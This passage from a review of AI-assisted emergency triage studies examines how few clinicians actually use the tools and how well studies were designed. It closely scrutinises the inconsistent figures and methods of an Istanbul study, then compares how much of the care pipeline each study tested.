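Yesil blames fatigue for the fall from 68% to 30%. Fatigue fits the pattern within a shift, but Yesil reports those figures for the start and end of the study period, and shifts were presumably no longer in the fourth week than in the first. Novelty wearing off would explain that trend better. Doctors may also have learned which cases the software helped with and, sensibly, stopped opening it for the rest. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether the doctors who stopped were missing useful advice.

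Low use limits how much a hospital can benefit from an accurate system. If 99% of outputs are appropriate but doctors open only 30% of them, only about 30% of patients can benefit. In Copenhagen, the alerts appeared automatically, but dispatchers still often did not act on them. The registration lists a target of 20,000 participants, including past records, and an estimated completion date of September 2026, so Shelly's group may publish more.

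### The Istanbul study and its odds ratio of 0.39

The most dramatic claim comes from Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*. The study took place at a public hospital in Istanbul that receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Over 23 days in October and November 2024, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with each of three systems:

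- Infermedica, a commercial program. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, the program asks further questions, and it then recommends a category.
- The ESI.
- The Manchester Triage System, in which the nurse follows a flowchart for each complaint to one of five colour-coded levels.

| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
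| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction out of 10 (lowest to highest score) | 9.0 (8 to 10) | 8.0 (7 to 9) | 7.0 (6 to 8) |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 39% lower than with the Emergency Severity Index.

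An effect this large would need a strong mechanism. The shorter wait is the obvious candidate, since 20 minutes can decide whether a patient with a severe bleed survives. But Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate life-saving treatment, for whom a few minutes matter most.

The confidence interval raises a further problem. The text gives no number of deaths, but the width of the interval depends mainly on how many there were. If $a$ and $b$ are the deaths in the two groups, and $c$ and $d$ the survivors, then

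$$\text{SE}(\ln \text{OR}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

where SE is the standard error and OR the odds ratio. An interval from 0.32 to 0.47 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.098. With 6,000 patients in each group and an odds ratio of 0.39, that requires about 370 deaths in the Manchester group and 150 in the Infermedica group. Boğa adjusted the odds ratio for other factors, which normally widens the interval, so the real numbers would have to be at least as high.

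That would mean 6% of the Manchester group died before leaving the department, although none had been unstable on arrival. Normally, well under 1% of all emergency department patients, including the sickest, die in the department. Either the interval is wrong or the hospital had an extraordinary number of deaths in three weeks, which the paper does not discuss.

It is also unclear how patients were allocated. Boğa calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others. The study excluded anyone who visited more than once during the 23 days, which triage staff could not have known at a patient's first visit. Dropping those patients after random allocation would normally leave groups of slightly different sizes, but each group has exactly 6,000. Boğa attributes the equal sizes to stratified randomisation. The description fits better with selecting patients from the records afterwards,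 in which case the type of triage was not randomly assigned.

Boğa defined risk groups by vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, using one standard for all three triage systems. Random allocation of 18,000 people should therefore have produced nearly identical proportions, but the Manchester group had twice as many patients at poor risk. If these patients were sicker on arrival, that alone could account for much of the difference in complications and deaths. If the triage system influenced the classification, the adjustment for severity is unreliable. The definition of poor risk also includes severely abnormal vital signs and a need for immediate treatment, so 2,404 patients seem to belong to a category that the study excluded.

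Several other figures do not fit the methods. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group, but the table reports errors among 6,000 patients in each: 57 with Infermedica, 130 with ESI and 162 with Manchester. Infermedica's reported error rate of 0.93% would be 2.8 of 300 charts. If the real counts were about 3 for Infermedica and 8 for Manchester, the difference could easily be due to chance.

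The satisfaction table likewise lists 6,000 patients in each group, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 answered the survey. No one in the Infermedica group gave a score below 8, and no one in the Manchester group gave one above 8. The standard deviations, 0.81 to 0.82, are what you would get if each group's scores were split evenly among three neighbouring values. Real surveys of thousands of patients rarely produce such results. The sample also has almost as many patients aged 76 to 85 as aged 26 to 35, which would be unusual in a city hospital unless the sampling deliberately balanced ages.

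The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. It waived consent on the grounds that the study involved nothing beyond standard care. But Boğa reports that the hospital's standard was a three-colour scale, which was not one of the three systems tested.

Boğa warns that the study cannot establish cause, and lists the single hospital, the short period and the staff's enthusiasm for a new tool as limitations. These are fair points, but they would also apply to a sound study. The contradictions in the data are more serious. Until someone resolves them, which would require the patient-level records, the odds ratio of 0.39 is not evidence that AI triage saves lives.

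### How much of the pipeline each study covered

| Study | Where the test began | What staff received | Compared with | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean voice entry | Speech at the triage desk | A record | Manual entry | Faster records, with weaker categorical fields |
| Taylor and colleagues | Data that nurses had entered | A triage level with reasons | The same departments earlier | Probably better flow; safety not clear from the figures above |
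| SHAKED | The electronic record | Suggestions, when doctors opened them | A parallel unit | Feasible to use, with no common serious harm; benefit unproven |
| Istanbul | Symptoms that nurses entered | A recommended category | Two other triage systems | Nothing reliable about deaths |

The two halves of the microphone pipeline have each been tested live, but in different hospitals and with different software. Cho and colleagues studied the steps from the nurse's speech to the record, while Taylor and colleagues studied the steps from a record typed by a nurse to the patient's stay.

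The studies also differ in how much freedom they gave staff. The American nurses saw a recommendation for every patient as part of their normal work and could overrule it, so the measured effect includes the cases in which they did. The doctors in SHAKED could choose not to open the software. A study that counts only the patients for whom a doctor opened it would measure its performance among willing users, often at the start of a shift. Comparing whole units, as SHAKED did, is a fairer test of whether installing the software helps.

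In a study of cardiac decision support across 12 emergency departments, included in Saleem and colleagues' review, less experienced staff reported more difficulty interpreting the model's output. They are also the staff most likely to need help, so an average over all staff could hide the group for whom the system works worst.

The Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly allocated an LLM's advice across 16 facilities, with thousands of patients, which shows that random allocation is feasible in routine care. In the emergency department, neither the three-department study nor the SHAKED evaluation allocated patients or clinicians at random. The only emergency department study that reports random allocation has figures that do not add up.
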